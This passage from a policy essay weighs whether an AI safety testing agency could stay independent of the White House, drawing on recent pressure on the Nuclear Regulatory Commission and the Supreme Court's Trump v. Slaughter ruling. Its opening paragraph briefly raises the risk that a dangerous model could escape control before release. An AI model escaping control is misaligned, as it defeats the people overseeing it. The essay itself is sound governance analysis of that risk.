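None of these designs leaves enough time for a full study of whether the model helps amateurs in a laboratory, so testers would need access well before day 1. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends reports at regular intervals during development and whenever training reaches a new scale, partly because a dangerous model could be stolen or escape control before anyone plans to release it.

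### Whether independence lasts

A civilian agency that can resist the Pentagon may still have trouble resisting the White House. The closest test is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over the AEC's regulatory work in 1975. Congress gave it five commissioners and shielded them from firing over policy. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025), which promotes advanced reactors, reports that the NRC now shares reactor oversight with two departments. It says the Energy Department authorizes research reactors and the Defense Department permits military ones.

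On February 18, 2025, Trump signed an order covering nearly all independent regulatory agencies. The order (Federal Register, 2025) requires them to submit significant rules to the White House for review before publication. They must also follow the president's and attorney general's interpretations of the law. The president's budget office can stop them from spending money on particular activities where the law allows. The order exempts the Federal Reserve's decisions on monetary policy.

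A second order, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (May 23, 2025), dealt with the NRC alone. In it, Trump complained that only two of the reactors the commission had authorized since 1978 had entered commercial operation. He set a maximum of 18 months for decisions on new reactors and ordered staff cuts. He also told the NRC to consult the defense and energy departments and the Environmental Protection Agency when it reconsidered radiation limits. The NRC would give a faster review to reactor designs that the defense or energy department had tested and found safe, and would not revisit risks that department had already addressed.

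The following month Trump fired one of the commissioners, Christopher Hanson, in an email that gave no reason. A White House spokeswoman told NPR that organizations work better when "leaders are rowing in the same direction", as Michigan Public's *President Trump fires a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025) reports. Hanson said Trump had removed him without cause.

At a later Senate hearing, Bradley Crowell, a Democrat and one of the remaining commissioners, said he could be fired "on any given day", according to E&E News' *Dem NRC members warn they could be fired over safety decisions*. The chairman at the time, David Wright, confirmed a meeting at which an administration official had told the NRC to expect to "rubber-stamp" reactors that the energy or defense department had approved. By February 2026 Trump had replaced Wright as chairman, and Camacho (2026) wrote in *How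 the NRC lost its independence* that the commission was no longer free from White House interference.

#### The administration's defense

The administration's argument has some force. Voters elect the president but cannot remove a commissioner, and Trump's February order presents presidential supervision as the way to hold regulators accountable. Truman also wanted the people in charge of atomic energy to answer directly to him. Congress itself told the NRC in 2024 not to limit the benefits of nuclear power unnecessarily. The Senate confirmed the NRC's new chairman, Ho Nieh, with votes from both parties, and in E&E News' *‘Not under attack’* he rejected claims of interference.

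Critics say the separation between promoting and regulating nuclear power is breaking down. In opening remarks published by the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee (2026), a senator accused the Energy Department of approving reactors hastily to speed up their later NRC licenses. The AI Now Institute's *Reinstate the Nuclear Regulatory Commission’s Independence* objects that the defense and energy departments want faster AI adoption, which needs electricity, and that they lack relevant experience with radiation limits. The objection about experience is the weaker of the two, since the Energy Department has handled radioactive material for decades.

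#### What the Supreme Court changed

On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president could fire members of the Federal Trade Commission without cause. The reasoning extends to other independent agencies, including the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, according to the National Law Review's *Supreme Court Rules That Independent Agency Commissioners Can Be Terminated* (2026). In *Trump v. Cook*, the Court voted 5–4 to treat the Federal Reserve differently because it belongs to a class of bodies that do not exercise executive power, according to DLA Piper (2026).

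Congress therefore could not protect an AI commission's members from dismissal as it protected the AEC's in 1946. A body that could block a model's release would almost certainly exercise executive power. A president could fire its members for refusing to approve a favored company's model or to block a rival's. A body that only tested models and published the results might be more likely to qualify for the exception, but the Court has not decided whether it would. The board that Hastings-Woodhouse proposed in 2025 has the same problem, because she based its appointments partly on the NRC's.

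The Military Liaison Committee could object to the AEC's decisions, but its findings did not replace the AEC's. The NRC is still a civilian agency, but the Pentagon's judgments now carry more weight there. In a final rule, the NRC allowed companies to use earlier approvals by the energy or defense department to help show that a commercial reactor is safe. A future president could similarly leave the NIST center formally in charge while ordering it to accept the NSA's test results.

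Expert advice is also vulnerable. In November 2026 the NRC announced a rule that focuses its independent safety committee on new and especially important issues. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) reports that the committee's chairman supported the change. Skipping routine reviews may let the committee use its time better. Because Congress had created the committee by law, Trump's May order could shrink it only to the legal minimum, but the NIST center has no such minimum.

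Openness at the NRC had less legal protection. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance says the new White House reviews ended a decades-old practice of letting the public see draft proposed rules when staff send them to the commissioners. An AI agency's practice of publishing test results could end just as quickly unless Congress required publication by law.

Industry may sometimes have reason to defend a regulator's independence. The Center on Global Energy Policy's *The Importance of an Independent Nuclear Safety Regulator* summarizes a February 2026 roundtable at Columbia University, where participants warned that doubts about the NRC could reduce public support for nuclear power and harm American interests abroad. They suggested that industry groups speak up for the commission. AI companies that want foreign customers to trust American safety tests have a similar interest, though Anthropic's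 experience in 2026 showed how much a public quarrel with the administration can hurt a company.
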